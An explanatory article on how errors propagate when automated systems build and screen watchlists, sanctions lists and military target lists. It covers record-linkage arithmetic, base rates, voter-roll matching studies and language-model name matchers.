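# Error propagation when automated systems assemble lists of people to sanction or target

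## What lists of people are and how they can be wrong

Governments, banks and armed forces keep lists of people they intend to stop, cut off from money, detain or kill. The practice is old, but software now often gathers the data, decides which records belong to one person, ranks candidates, and compares each traveller or bank customer with the finished list. Any of these steps can go wrong, and the later ones mostly treat the output of the earlier ones as correct. Error propagation occurs when an error passes from one stage or database to later ones, where it may be copied, hidden or enlarged. How much harm results depends on the kind of list and the kind of error, and public arguments about lists often fail to distinguish these kinds.

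### From raw data to a name on a list

A name passes through roughly eight stages. Someone collects data about people. An analyst or a program joins the records that seem to describe the same person, which is called record linkage. Someone judges whether that person meets the list's criteria, an official approves the entry, and the keeper of the list distributes copies. Front-line users then match the people they meet against their copy and act on the result. The last stage is correction, which may never happen.

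The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* (2024) describes how the US government builds and uses its terrorist watchlist. Staff at intelligence and law-enforcement agencies nominate people for the list whom they come across in case files and raw reports. Analysts at the National Counterterrorism Center or the FBI vet each nomination, and the FBI-run centre that keeps the watchlist checks it against minimum criteria. The centre then exports parts of the list to airport screeners, border officers, visa officials, police, military bases, some foreign governments and some private companies. The process is partly a loop, because when one of these users meets a possible match, the encounter can yield new information that may go back into the watchlist. A stop caused by a mistaken match could therefore add information to a record that a later analyst treats as evidence.

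A name can be approved for a list with little review. The UN Security Council committee that lists people associated with ISIL and Al-Qaida approves a proposed listing if no member objects within ten working days, according to its *Guidelines of the Committee for the Conduct of Its Work* (2023). A member can place a hold on a proposal, but a proposal still on hold after six months (nine in extraordinary circumstances) counts as approved unless a resolution sets another period. States then pass the name on to banks, airports, seaports, consulates and charities. A bank that receives the name cannot tell whether fifteen governments examined the case and agreed or hardly anyone opened the file.

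*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the conflict-monitoring group Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows similar stages at the speed of a battle. The story is fictional and simplified, so it provides no measurements, but it shows how the steps connect. A phone enters a building under surveillance and sends a text, which a program translates while the duty translator is away. Software uses telecoms registration data to link the SIM card to a man called Christo. A scoring program rates him seven out of ten, the level at which the system classes people as enemy fighters. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the result. The person carrying the phone may not be the SIM card's registered owner, but every step after the software links the card to Christo concerns the registered owner.

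### Watchlists, sanctions lists and target lists

A watchlist is meant to alert officials and companies to people they should stop, search, refuse or report. CBS News (2023) quoted Russ Travers, who helped create the US terrorist watchlist, as cautioning that an entry means some agency thinks the person "needs a closer look", not that the person is a terrorist.

People are usually added to the US terrorist watchlist on reasonable suspicion, which is well short of proof, and the consequences vary widely. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes them. People on the No Fly List, whom officials must also judge to pose a threat of a terrorist attack, cannot board any flight to, from or over the United States. People on two "selectee" lists face extra screening at airports. A further group, the "exceptions", does not meet the reasonable-suspicion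 standard. These people have some connection to a suspect, and US citizens among them may lose access to faster airport screening. The watchlist can therefore include a suspected bomber and, perhaps, the suspect's flatmate. Neither is likely to know they are listed, because the government generally does not confirm or deny entries.

A sanctions list publicly names people and organisations whose assets banks must freeze and whom others may not deal with. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the best-known one. OFAC's *Updating Provisions Related to Blocking and Other Actions Related to Specific Property* (2024) explains that once OFAC designates a person, the freeze covers all of that person's property within US jurisdiction, and Americans generally may not do business involving it.

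On paper, listing someone requires only modest evidence. A lawyers' note in the National Law Review (2015) reports that OFAC describes its burden as "reason to believe", though its files usually contain far more because the agency expects lawsuits. Britain's *Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018* requires "reasonable grounds to suspect". The UN committee wants evidence of association with the group but does not require a criminal charge, since it regards the sanctions as preventive. Courts do not demand much more. In *Diegelmann v. Yellen* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia upheld the listing of two metals traders under a test that requires more than a scintilla of evidence, but can be met by less than would make the allegation more likely than not. That test applies to a judge's review, not to OFAC's original decision, but it suggests that a court would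 strike out a listing only if the file were very weak.

A target list is a list of people or places that an armed force may attack or seize. The laws of war allow a force to attack the other side's fighters, and to attack civilians only while they take a direct part in the hostilities. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which the United States and Israel have not ratified, adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Remaining doubt is therefore a reason not to attack under the Protocol, whereas reasonable suspicion is enough to act on for watchlists and sanctions. Mistakes in watchlists and sanctions can also be partly undone, since a bank can unfreeze an account and an airline can rebook a passenger, although neither can give back a lost job or a missed funeral. A person killed in a strike cannot file a complaint, and the death cannot be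 undone.

Entries also move between lists with different standards. Under an urgent procedure in the British Act, a minister may list a person without meeting the "reasonable grounds" test if the United States, the European Union, Australia or Canada already has a comparable sanction on that person and the minister thinks a quick listing is in the public interest. The entry lapses after 56 days unless the minister certifies that the ordinary test is met or that the urgent conditions still hold, and the second option extends it by only another 56 days. A foreign government's judgement can therefore substitute for a British one for up to sixteen weeks. If the foreign entry was a mistake, the British list repeats it, and the two lists appear to agree.

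### Four ways to be wrong

With standards this low, a list can meet its own rules and still contain many harmless people. An innocent person whose conduct gave fair grounds for suspicion was properly on a watchlist under its criteria. Whether the criteria are fair is a separate dispute. The errors below are failures to follow the list's own rules, and all of them can be illustrated with Tomas Varga, an invented freight broker born in 1980.

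Suppose that a different Tomas Varga, an arms dealer, is on a sanctions list, and the broker's bank freezes his account because the name and birth year match. This is a **false match**, which means treating a person as someone else who is on the list. The entry is accurate, and deleting it would help only the arms dealer. The broker needs the bank to recognize that it has the wrong man. OFAC allows an institution that froze property through mistaken identity to release it and report the release, or to ask OFAC for a "Compliance Release". Only the institution can make that request, so the broker has to persuade his bank. The bank has a reason to hesitate, since releasing property in which a listed person has an interest can bring civil penalties. A release at one bank also doesn't prevent another bank's software from making the same false match.

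Suppose instead that an analyst mixes up the two men's shipping records and the agency lists the broker himself. This is a **wrong listing**, an entry for someone who does not meet the list's own criteria. Every bank that then freezes his account has identified him correctly, so a procedure for mistaken identity can't help him. He needs the agency to review its evidence. Better matching software would harm him further, because banks would find him more reliably.

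Now suppose the agency was right, and Varga moved cargo for a sanctioned firm until he quit in 2019. His entry has become a **stale record**, one that was once correct and no longer is. The original evidence was sound, so he has to prove that something has changed instead of disputing it. US law recognises both routes. The D.C. Circuit (2020), a federal appeals court, held that a sanctioned man seeking removal had to show that the rationale for listing him "was never true or is no longer true". According to the lawyers' note in the National Law Review, arguing that the rationale was never true is less likely to succeed, and OFAC typically expects a petitioner to acknowledge the past conduct and give an assurance that it has stopped for good. Varga can honestly do that if he quit in 2019, but not if an analyst confused him with an arms dealer.

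Whether a record can become outdated depends partly on the tense of the criteria. The order behind the metals traders' listing covers anyone who operates "or [has] operated" in the Russian sector concerned, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia read this as setting no time limit. The British Act also covers a person who "is or has been" involved in a listed activity. Under such wording, a man who stopped years ago still meets the criteria, and his removal depends on whether officials think the listing still serves a purpose.

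The fourth error is the **missed match**, a failure to recognise a listed person. For example, the arms dealer opens an account as "Thomas Warga" and the bank's software doesn't match him to the list. Accepting looser spellings will catch him, but it will also wrongly flag more people with similar names, like the freight broker.

Official terms do not always distinguish these categories. GAO uses "misidentified" both for people who share a name or birth date with someone on the watchlist and for people who stayed on it after their inclusion was no longer merited. It also describes a case that fits more than one category, in which an innocent traveller's identifiers end up inside a suspect's record. The error happened when someone joined the records, but it causes a false match every time the traveller shows a passport, because the passport details agree with the record. Border officers can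 create an override so that they stop referring the traveller for inspection, and the airport screening agency keeps a Cleared List for the same purpose. Each measure helps the traveller at that agency but leaves the identifiers in the suspect's record, which other users of the watchlist may also hold.

### Rare targets and the meaning of an error rate

Four quantities describe how well any test sorts people, whether the test is a name-matching program, a score or an analyst's judgement. Sensitivity is the share of the people who belong on the list whom the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of the people who do not belong on the list whom the test flags anyway. The base rate is the share of the searched population that belongs on the list. Precision, the quantity that matters to an officer deciding whether to act on a flag, is the share of flagged people who belong on the list.

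Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000,000 belong on the list, and a test correctly flags 99% of them (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else (its false positive rate).

| | Belong on the list | Do not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The test finds 99 of the 100. It also flags 9,999 people who have no business on the list, so its precision is 99 out of 10,098, a little under 1%. In general, writing *s* for sensitivity, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate:

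precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising sensitivity to 100% therefore adds one correct flag and barely changes precision. Cutting the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.01%, helps far more, but still leaves about 100 wrong flags alongside the 99 right ones. Precision also rises if the same test is run on a group in which more people belong on the list, reaching 50% when one person in a hundred does. A screening program's precision thus depends partly on the population it screens, so a figure from one setting does not carry over to another. In practice, nobody knows the true base rate of, say, terrorists among airline passengers, and the length of the watchlist is a poor guide to it because the watchlist's accuracy is itself in question.

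The same table shows why an error rate is meaningless without its denominator. The test is wrong about 1% of everyone tested (10,000 of 1,000,000 people), but about 99% of the people it flags (9,999 of 10,098). A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure, and a lawyer for the flagged people could truthfully quote the second. The overall error rate can also make a useless program look good. A program that never flagged anybody would be wrong only about the 100 people it should have flagged, so its error rate would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the test's.

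Real figures have the same ambiguity. GAO found that Americans filed roughly 20,000 complaints with the US government's redress program for travellers between December 2021 and September 2023, and that 289 of them concerned the terrorist watchlist. In 21 of those 289, officials had mistaken someone who was not on the watchlist for someone who was. That is 7% of the watchlist-related complaints and about 0.1% of all complaints. Neither percentage is the rate at which screening misidentifies travellers. Calculating that rate would also require the number of people screened and the number who were misidentified but never complained.

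The same error rate can imply very different numbers of civilians on a targeting list, depending on how the rate is defined. In a hypothetical territory of 1,000,000 people, 20,000 of them fighters, a targeting program has "a 10% error rate". If this means that a tenth of the people it flags are civilians, and it flags 20,000 people, then 2,000 civilians are on the list. If it means that the program flags a tenth of all civilians, then 98,000 are on the list.

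## Deciding whether two records describe the same person

Before a bank freezes Tomas Varga's account, its software has to determine that his customer record and an entry on the sanctions list describe the same man. Analysts face the same problem earlier, when they work out which shipping records, phone registrations and travel bookings belong to a person they are considering listing. Records from different offices rarely share a reliable identifying number, so they have to be matched on names, birth dates and addresses, which different people can share and clerks can record incorrectly. The standard method for weighing these details comes from Canadian population statistics of the 1950s and 1960s, and it can be used to calculate fairly exactly when a match is credible.

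### Weighing agreements and disagreements

In *Automatic Linkage of Vital Records* (1959), Newcombe, Kennedy and colleagues wanted to study whether families with hereditary disease had more or fewer children than others. They had to match 34,138 births registered in British Columbia in 1955 to the parents' marriages among 114,471 marriage records from 1946 to 1955. About 10% of the correct links for live births contained a discrepancy, such as a respelled surname or a different first initial, so a rule requiring perfect agreement would have missed those families.

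Their solution was to weigh each detail by how much it should change one's belief that the records match. If both records say that the husband and wife were born in British Columbia, the agreement is weak evidence of a match, but it is strong evidence if both say that he was born in Switzerland and she in New Zealand.

Two probabilities express this for any field. The first, *m*, is the probability that two records agree on the field when they describe the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make mistakes. The second, *u*, is the probability that the records of two different people agree on the field by coincidence. The match weight, which says how strongly a field counts for or against a match, is then:

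- if the field agrees: log₂(*m*/*u*)
- if the field disagrees: log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*))

Because the weights are logarithms, a program can add them up across fields. Each extra point doubles the odds that the records match, so ten points multiply the odds by about 1,000. Agreement on a rarer name adds more points. A surname shared by one person in 1,000 adds about ten, compared with fewer than seven for a surname shared by one in 100.

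Newcombe and colleagues checked the results on about a fifth of their files. The computer had found 98.3% of the possible links, and 0.7% of the links it made were false. They rightly considered this good enough for statistics, because a few wrongly linked families barely change an average. But when the links are used to list people to arrest, a single false one can lead to the arrest of the wrong person.

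### Two thresholds and a band for clerks

Fellegi and Sunter turned the approach into a formal theory in *Theory for Record Linkage* (1969). The theory is still widely used, according to Murray's *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016). A program compares each pair's total weight with two thresholds. It links pairs above the upper threshold, rejects pairs below the lower one, and sends the rest to clerks, who can look for more evidence.

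The user sets the thresholds by choosing two tolerable error rates, μ (the share of non-matching pairs that the program links) and λ (the share of matching pairs that it rejects). The program ranks every pattern of agreement and disagreement by its ratio *m*/*u*. It accepts patterns from the top until the first error rate reaches μ, and rejects patterns from the bottom until the second reaches λ. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two error rates leaves fewer pairs for clerks to review.

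This is a guarantee about workload. It does not imply that a linked pair is probably a match, because μ is a false positive rate and true matches are rare. Suppose an agency compares 10,000 listed people with 1,000,000 records, and 1,000 of the ten billion pairs are true matches. A μ of one in a million would allow 10,000 false links, ten for every true match. Fellegi and Sunter noted in their appendix that neither the theorem nor its proof uses the prior probability of a match, and that this would change if the aim were to minimise the overall chance of a mistake.

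An official about to act on a match needs to know the probability that it is right. Binette and Steorts, in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), recommend interpreting the method as a way to calculate that probability. The calculation starts with the odds of a match before any fields are compared, then multiplies them by *m*/*u* for each field that agrees.

### A worked match

With 1,000 true matches among ten billion pairs, the prior odds that any given pair is a match are 1 in 10 million. The figures below are invented but realistic enough to show the scale.

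| Field | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surname carried by 1 person in 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 950 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| First name carried by 1 person in 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | +6.5 | −3.3 |
| Full birth date | 0.97 | 0.00004 | 24,250 | +14.6 | −5.1 |

Suppose two records agree on both names. The probability that they describe the same person is still only about 0.85%. The likelihood ratios for the two names, 950 and 90, multiply to 85,500, and multiplying that by prior odds of 1 in 10 million gives odds of 0.00855. Counting pairs gives the same answer. If all the names are this common, about 855 of the 1,000 true matches agree on both names, but so do 100,000 pairs of strangers.

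Now add the birth date. The odds rise by a factor of 24,250, to about 207 to 1, and the probability to 99.5%. Some 829 true matches remain, with only four pairs of strangers among them. (The other 171 true matches disagree on at least one field, so a rule that requires all three to agree misses them.)

If the surname is ten times as common, the odds fall to about 21 to 1 and the probability to 95%. There are about 40 false matches instead of four, although the records agree on the same fields. A rule such as "name and date of birth must match" therefore exposes people with common surnames to ten times the risk of a false match. The probability drops just as far if only 100 of the listed people are in the file instead of 1,000, and the agency will seldom know how many are.

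### What breaks the model

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the fields are independent. When two records describe different people, agreement on one field must not make agreement on another more likely, and when they describe the same person, an error in one field must not make an error in another more likely. Real names and dates are not independent in this way. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that American voters named June were often born in June, and that those named Josefina were often born on 19 March, the associated name day. Newcombe and colleagues had earlier found a more extreme case in their marriage file. Nearly 80% of the pairs of coded family names occurred only once, but one pair appeared in roughly 100 marriages. It consisted of two "East Indian" names, one passed from mother to daughter and the other from father to son. The description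 fits Kaur and Singh, which many Sikhs use.

In the worked example, suppose that one in 20 men with Varga's surname has his first name, compared with one in 100 in the general population. The first name's ratio falls from 90 to 18, and the number of false matches rises fivefold. A program that uses the general frequency will still report 99.5%. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage was "quite robust" against such departures when the files hold enough identifying information. That is plausible for ranking, since the highest-scoring pairs will mostly still be the most likely matches. But they also warned that the weights would lose their meaning as probabilities, and a person deciding whether to freeze an account relies on the probability.

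Default birth dates are more damaging because the match depends so heavily on the birth date. Goel and colleagues found that 14% of the vote records from the 2012 US election had a birthday on the first of a month, when a little over 3% would be normal. Officials sometimes enter such a date when they don't know the real one. If one record in 500 gives 1 January 1980 as the date of birth, agreement on that date has a ratio of 485, not 24,250. The match that seemed 99.5% certain is then about 81% certain, or 29% with the more common surname. If a visa file used default dates in the same way, its false matches would be concentrated among people whose true birth dates nobody recorded.

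**Transliteration**, the writing of a name in another alphabet, lowers *m*. If two offices spell a listed man's surname the same way only half the time, a different spelling is weak evidence against a match, about −1 point. A program that applies the general penalty of −4.3 will give a true match with the right first name and birth date a probability of about 1%, when it should be 10%, perhaps high enough for a clerk to review. Treating several spellings as equivalent recovers such matches but raises *u*. The same trade-off applies to commercial name-screening products.

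Spelling differences can also keep two records from being compared at all. Comparing every record with every other takes a lot of computing, so most programs use **blocking**, sorting the records into groups and comparing only within a group. Newcombe and colleagues grouped records by Soundex, a code made of a surname's first letter and three digits for its later sounds. The code absorbs many misspellings, but Gaddafi and Qaddafi begin with different letters and would go into different groups. In the British Columbia files, spelling differences that changed the code caused the computer to miss 1.6% of the links, nearly all of those it missed. Blocking removes some false matches too. As Fellegi and Sunter pointed out, the program in effect treats every pair it never compares as a non-match.

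Two people picked in advance are unlikely to share a name and date of birth, but a search through a large file can find many such pairs by coincidence. This is an example of the **birthday problem**. In a room of 23 people, the odds are about even that two share a birthday, because 23 people form 253 pairs. A thousand people with the same name and birth year form 499,500 pairs, and about 1,370 of those pairs will share a birthday by coincidence. When an agency searches one file for duplicates, doubling the number of people produces about four times as many coincidences. When it compares a fixed list with a growing file, false links grow in proportion to the file, as Newcombe and colleagues warned. Goel and colleagues counted about three million pairs of 2012 vote records with the same first name, last name and date of birth.

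The last problem is that programs usually judge one pair of records at a time, even though the decisions constrain each other. If records A and B describe the same person, and B and C do too, then so do A and C. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) calls the assumption that record comparisons are independent "strictly speaking, untenable" for this reason. Sadinle (2016), in *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*, describes how the Fellegi–Sunter rule can link two similar records in one file to the same record in another, implying that both describe one person, even when each person is assumed to appear only once in each file. He adds that, because the rule ignores such conflicts, the conditions for its optimality do not hold in practice.

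A database might hold records for two men named Tomas Varga, a freight broker born on 14 March 1980 and an arms dealer born on 2 September 1980. It might also hold a hotel's entry for "T. Varga, 1980", a tourist named Teodor. A direct comparison of the broker with the dealer would count the birth dates against a match. But the hotel entry conflicts with neither man's record, so a program may link it to both and then merge everything connected to it. The merged record treats three people as one man with two birth dates. An analyst may not find the two dates odd, because people who evade sanctions do use false ones. The record will also match strangers born on either day. Analysts may have merged two men's identities before a US air strike in Takhar, Afghanistan, in 2010.

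If each person appears at most once in each file, a program can prevent double links by choosing the best overall one-to-one pairing. Sadinle's method also lets the program leave doubtful records unlinked. The one-to-one constraint doesn't suit intelligence files, because one suspect may legitimately have dozens of records.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

The arithmetic so far assumed that *m*, *u* and the number of true matches were known. Fellegi and Sunter found a way to estimate them from the files alone. With three independent fields, a computer can count how often each field agrees, how often each pair of fields agrees, and how often all three agree. Those seven counts are enough to solve for the seven unknowns, which are three values of *m*, three of *u*, and the number of true matches. The solution gives an error rate without anyone reviewing pairs of records. But if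 the fields aren't independent, both the matches and the estimated error rate will be wrong, and the program may report a low error rate on the files where it makes the most errors. Goel and colleagues also cite earlier work in which linkage models became less accurate as the overlap between files shrank and true matches became rarer.

It is safer to check links against evidence that played no part in the matching. Newcombe and colleagues re-sorted their files without one of the surname codes and found links that the code had hidden. For doubtful pairs, they went back to the original registration forms and compared full first names. The proceedings of a US federal workshop, *Record Linkage Techniques—1985* (Kilss and Alvey, 1985), include a recommendation for more research on linkage errors, with two promising methods: matching the same files in several ways, and contacting a sample of the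 linked people to check. The keeper of a secret watchlist can hardly contact the people on it. US voter lists are better to study because researchers can obtain them, and because a bad match there can also deprive someone of something important.

### Crosscheck and the search for double voters

Americans who move to another state often stay registered to vote in their old one, and some officials worry that people vote in both. The Interstate Crosscheck Program, a consortium of states that has since closed, looked for such cases by comparing first name, last name and date of birth. In 2012 it checked more than 45 million registrations and flagged over a million. It later publicly reported 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states.

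Goel and colleagues first estimated how much double voting there was in the whole country. They began with 126 million vote records from 2012 and set aside those with first-of-the-month birthdays and those from seven states with unreliable data. In the remaining 104 million they found 763,133 pairs with the same name and birth date. For each combination of name and birth year, they calculated how many pairs should share a birthday by chance, allowing for the season, the day of the week and the first name, and subtracted that number. For *n* people among whom *M* pairs share a birthday, with *q* the probability that two of them do so by chance, the estimated number of double voters is:

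(*M* − *q* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2) / (1 − *q*)

The estimate for a single name is mostly noise, but the noise largely averages out over the whole file. The estimated total is about 21,700 double votes, which means that 97% of the matching pairs were two different people. Scaled up to the full electorate, this is about one double vote for every 4,000 voters. An older method, which ignored changing fashions in first names, gives about 200,000 double votes on the same data. Most of that nearly tenfold error comes from wrongly assuming that people's first names are independent of their year of birth.

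Even the lower figure is probably too high, since a clerk can mark the wrong person as having voted. Goel and colleagues compared paper poll books with electronic records in 47 Philadelphia precincts and found that 1% of the registrations with no vote in the poll book had one in the electronic file. If that rate held nationally, the estimate would fall to about one double vote in 13,000. An error rate of 1.3% would account for nearly all the apparent double votes.

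Their second test used an identifier that Crosscheck's matching had left out. Iowa gave them its list of 100,140 pairs from 2012, with a note of whether the last four digits of the two Social Security numbers agreed. Only one pair of strangers in 10,000 would share those digits by chance. For 34,900 pairs both states knew the digits:

| Which registration somebody used to vote in 2012 | Same digits (one person) | Different digits (two people) |
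|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only the older | 2,542 | 1,678 |
| Only the newer, or date unknown | 9,430 | 2,581 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| All pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

The match was right about 74% of the time when used to find people registered twice, but in only 7 of 1,483 cases (0.5%) when used to find people who voted twice. The rule and the records were the same in both calculations. The results differ because many people leave an old registration behind but hardly any use it to vote a second time, while two strangers with the same name will often both vote. The nationwide method had predicted 0.6% when applied to the Crosscheck states, which is good support for the method.

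The table also shows how a correct match can lead to a wrong decision. Crosscheck advised states to cancel the older of two registrations when the digits agreed and the middle names were consistent. But 2,542 people had voted using only the older registration, so cancelling it would have impeded more than 300 legitimate votes for every double vote prevented. The older registration can be the one in use because some states record the date a voter first registered while others record the date of the last change, and because people move back to where they used to live. For 65% of Iowa's pairs, at least one state didn't have the digits. The pairs with known digits are not a random sample, but Goel and colleagues calculate that five or ten times as much double voting would not change the conclusion. Indiana had nevertheless passed a law to cancel older registrations based on a matching name and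 birth date alone.

### Wisconsin's supposed movers

The Electronic Registration Information Center, a nonprofit that helps states maintain their voter lists, looks for voters who may have moved by comparing registrations with driving-licence records, postal changes of address and other states' lists. In October 2017 it gave Wisconsin the names of 341,855 such voters. The state sent each of them a postcard. Only 6,153 replied that they were still at the same address, and the state removed the other 335,702 from the rolls.

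Some of those people then came to vote in February 2018. Wisconsin restored 12,133 registrations whose data looked doubtful and put most of the remaining names into separate poll books for that year's later elections. A voter who still lived at the old address could sign the book and vote. In *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021) used these signatures to identify errors in the list of supposed movers. They collected poll books from a random sample of places, covering 60,145 supposed movers, and looked up each person in the state's voter files from before and after the elections.

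At least 4% of the supposed movers had voted from the address that ERIC's data had marked as out of date. This figure is a minimum because it misses people who hadn't moved and didn't vote. Among the supposed movers who did vote, the share was about 9%, which Huber and colleagues regard as a likely upper limit for the whole group. In the main sample, about 6.5% of minority voters on the list had voted from the flagged address, compared with 2.7% of white voters. Adjusting for flats and shared households, which the researchers had expected to explain the gap, made almost no difference. They suspect that frequent moves, which are more common among minority voters, make it harder to tell which address is the latest.

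The program made false matches, but it also made errors that perfect matching would not have prevented. Often the records did belong to the right person, who had registered a car at a business address or a holiday home, and the program treated that address as a new residence.

The postcard was meant to catch such errors but mostly failed. Together, the 12,133 restored registrations and the roughly 9,000 people who voted from their old address come to more than three times the number who replied. The state had treated a lack of reply as confirmation that the person had moved, when it was very weak evidence. Huber and colleagues still think states should use ERIC, since most of the people it flagged really had moved. Swift and Loving (2026), in a draft based on changes to more than 35.5 million registrations, find some further support for using it. States that required extra procedures for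 spotting movers identified them less accurately, and ERIC membership seemed to reduce the effect.

A missed match can also keep someone from voting. Georgia used to require a new registration to agree exactly with driving-licence or Social Security records, so a typing error could put an eligible citizen's registration on hold. *(Almost) all of entity resolution*, the published version of Binette and Steorts's review, describes research suggesting that non-white voters could bear most of that burden. Strict matching, which protects innocent people when a match leads to punishment, harms them when they need a match to exercise a right.

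### Language models as matchers

People can often see at a glance that two differently worded records describe the same thing, so language models are an obvious candidate for this task, which computer scientists call entity matching. *Beyond Scale and Generation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually careful comparison of three model designs. A bi-encoder converts each record separately into a list of numbers and compares the two lists. A cross-encoder processes both records together and outputs a score. A generative matcher also processes both together, but outputs a written answer such as yes or no. The researchers trained Qwen3 models of each design in three sizes and three versions, on nine datasets, and repeated each set-up five times, for 1,215 training runs in all.

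Models that read the two records together did better at every size than bi-encoders, which encode each record separately. Generative matchers did about as well as cross-encoders on data like their training data, and better on data that differed from it, such as a new dataset. Bi-encoders did badly on such data. Larger models were not reliably better. When the test data differed from the training data, they tended to rely more on surface features that had happened to predict a match in training, which produced more false matches. The largest model tested had only eight billion parameters, so the result may not hold for today's leading systems.

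These results are also hard to apply to lists of people. The nine datasets cover products, software, publications, books and films, and 9% to 42% of their pairs are true matches. The six test sets in *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) are similar, at 9% to 22%. Suppose a model finds 90% of true matches and wrongly accepts 1% of non-matching pairs. On a benchmark where one pair in ten is a match, 91% of the pairs it accepts are right. On the pairs from the worked example that already agree on first name and surname, it accepts about 770 true matches and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 43%. The choice of test pairs also affects published comparisons. In *Unlocking the Power of Large Language Models for Multi-table Entity Matching* (2026), two earlier language-model matchers found most of the true matches in some music datasets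 but had lower precision, which the paper attributes to the set of candidate pairs it used.

Zhang and colleagues note that generative matchers typically return a verdict in words and not a score, which is another drawback for this purpose. One can derive a rough score from the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no", but a system that keeps only the word has no score to combine with the prior odds and cannot pick out doubtful pairs to send to a clerk.

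## False matches when names are screened against sanctions lists

The software that flagged Tomas Varga probably did not estimate the probability that he was the arms dealer. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, describes the usual design, in which a program scores how similar two names look and flags the pair if the score passes a threshold. Unlike a match weight, this score does not depend on how common a name is, so two identical names score 100 whether one person or ten thousand people have that name.

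### From the published list to a frozen account

A bank first loads the government's list into its screening system, often through a vendor. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has assessed more than 150 firms' sanctions controls since February 2022, and its *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) describes many faults at this step. Some vendors' lists had errors or omissions. Some systems excluded one-word names by default, and some names were too long and failed without raising an alert. Customer records also had gaps, including placeholder birth dates.

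The program then normalises the names, typically by converting them to lower case and removing accents, punctuation and titles. It then uses **fuzzy matching** to find names that are similar but not identical. One common measure is **edit distance**, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into the other. Another, Jaro-Winkler, counts the characters two names share and gives extra weight to a shared beginning. Some programs also compare phonetic codes such as Soundex. In 2020, OFAC described its *Sanctions List Search Tool* as combining Jaro-Winkler with Soundex. The tool compared the full names, then compared them part by part, and reported the higher score, which depended only on the name.

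Whether a screening program flags a name can depend on how it handles a hyphen. Huyut (2026) notes in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* that the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman becomes Abdurrahman in Turkish spelling. Suppose the sanctions list has an Abd al-Rahman Haddad (an invented man) and a Turkish customer's passport says Abdurrahman Haddad. If the program replaces the hyphen with a space, the listed name becomes "abd al rahman haddad", which has 20 characters counting spaces. Changing it to "abdurrahman haddad" takes two substitutions and two deletions, so the similarity is 1 − 4/20, or 80%. If the program instead joins the parts of the first name, the listed name becomes "abdalrahman haddad", which needs only two substitutions in 18 characters, for a similarity of 89%. With a threshold of 85%, a bank that joins the parts gets an alert and a bank that separates them with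 spaces doesn't, although both use the same list and formula. Soundex doesn't resolve the difference, because it codes the joined first name as A134 and the Turkish one as A136.

Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested name screening using 7,103 entries for people on the British and EU lists. He invented 12,200 customers, 1,200 of whom were listed people with altered names or birth dates. A fuzzy matcher with a threshold of 85 found every listed person whose name was unchanged, but only 69% of those with Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Adding a second program that compares numerical representations of names raised this to 74%.

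OFAC declines to recommend a threshold for balancing missed matches against false alerts because, it says, the facts of each search differ. It leaves each firm to choose a threshold based on its own risk assessment.

When a score passes the threshold, the system raises an alert and an analyst compares the customer's details with the list entry. The analyst clears the alert if, say, the birth dates conflict, and otherwise passes it to a more senior investigator, who may ask the customer for documents. The two Vargas have different birthdays, so the analyst could clear the broker in seconds if the list entry gave a full birth date, but not if it gave only the year. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* (2015) recommended that firms discuss anything short of an exact match with the agency before blocking a transaction, unless they had other information that the customer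 was a sanctions target. In guidance revised in September 2026, OFAC tells firms to compare all the available details and lets them proceed if they can reasonably determine that the match is wrong. The agency also says that it does not confirm matches or false positives, so Varga's bank now has more responsibility for the decision about him.

A person whose name triggers an alert may have to wait for the firm to resolve it. About 44% of the firms in the FCA's findings said they resolved name alerts within one working day on average, but over a quarter took three to five days.

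### How many alerts are false

Vendors often say that more than 90% of sanctions alerts are false. *How we built a sanctions screening API*, a post by the screening software vendor Verifex, puts the figure at 90–95% with no source beside it, and the number's origin is unclear. Vendors of more precise software also have an obvious reason to quote a high figure.

The claim is nevertheless plausible, and its figure is probably too low for many firms. Among firms that screen and file crime returns with the FCA, 95% had not found a single true match among their customers since 2022, and 98% had found none among the payments they screened. As far as anyone knows, every alert that reviewers resolved at those firms was false. These percentages are shares of firms, however, and a few large banks may produce most of the alerts and true matches. They also exclude listed people whom the software missed.

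Because few bank customers are on sanctions lists, even good screening software will produce mostly false alerts. Suppose ten of a bank's million customers are listed, and its software flags all ten but also wrongly flags one in every 2,000 of the others. About 500 of its 510 alerts (98%) would be false.

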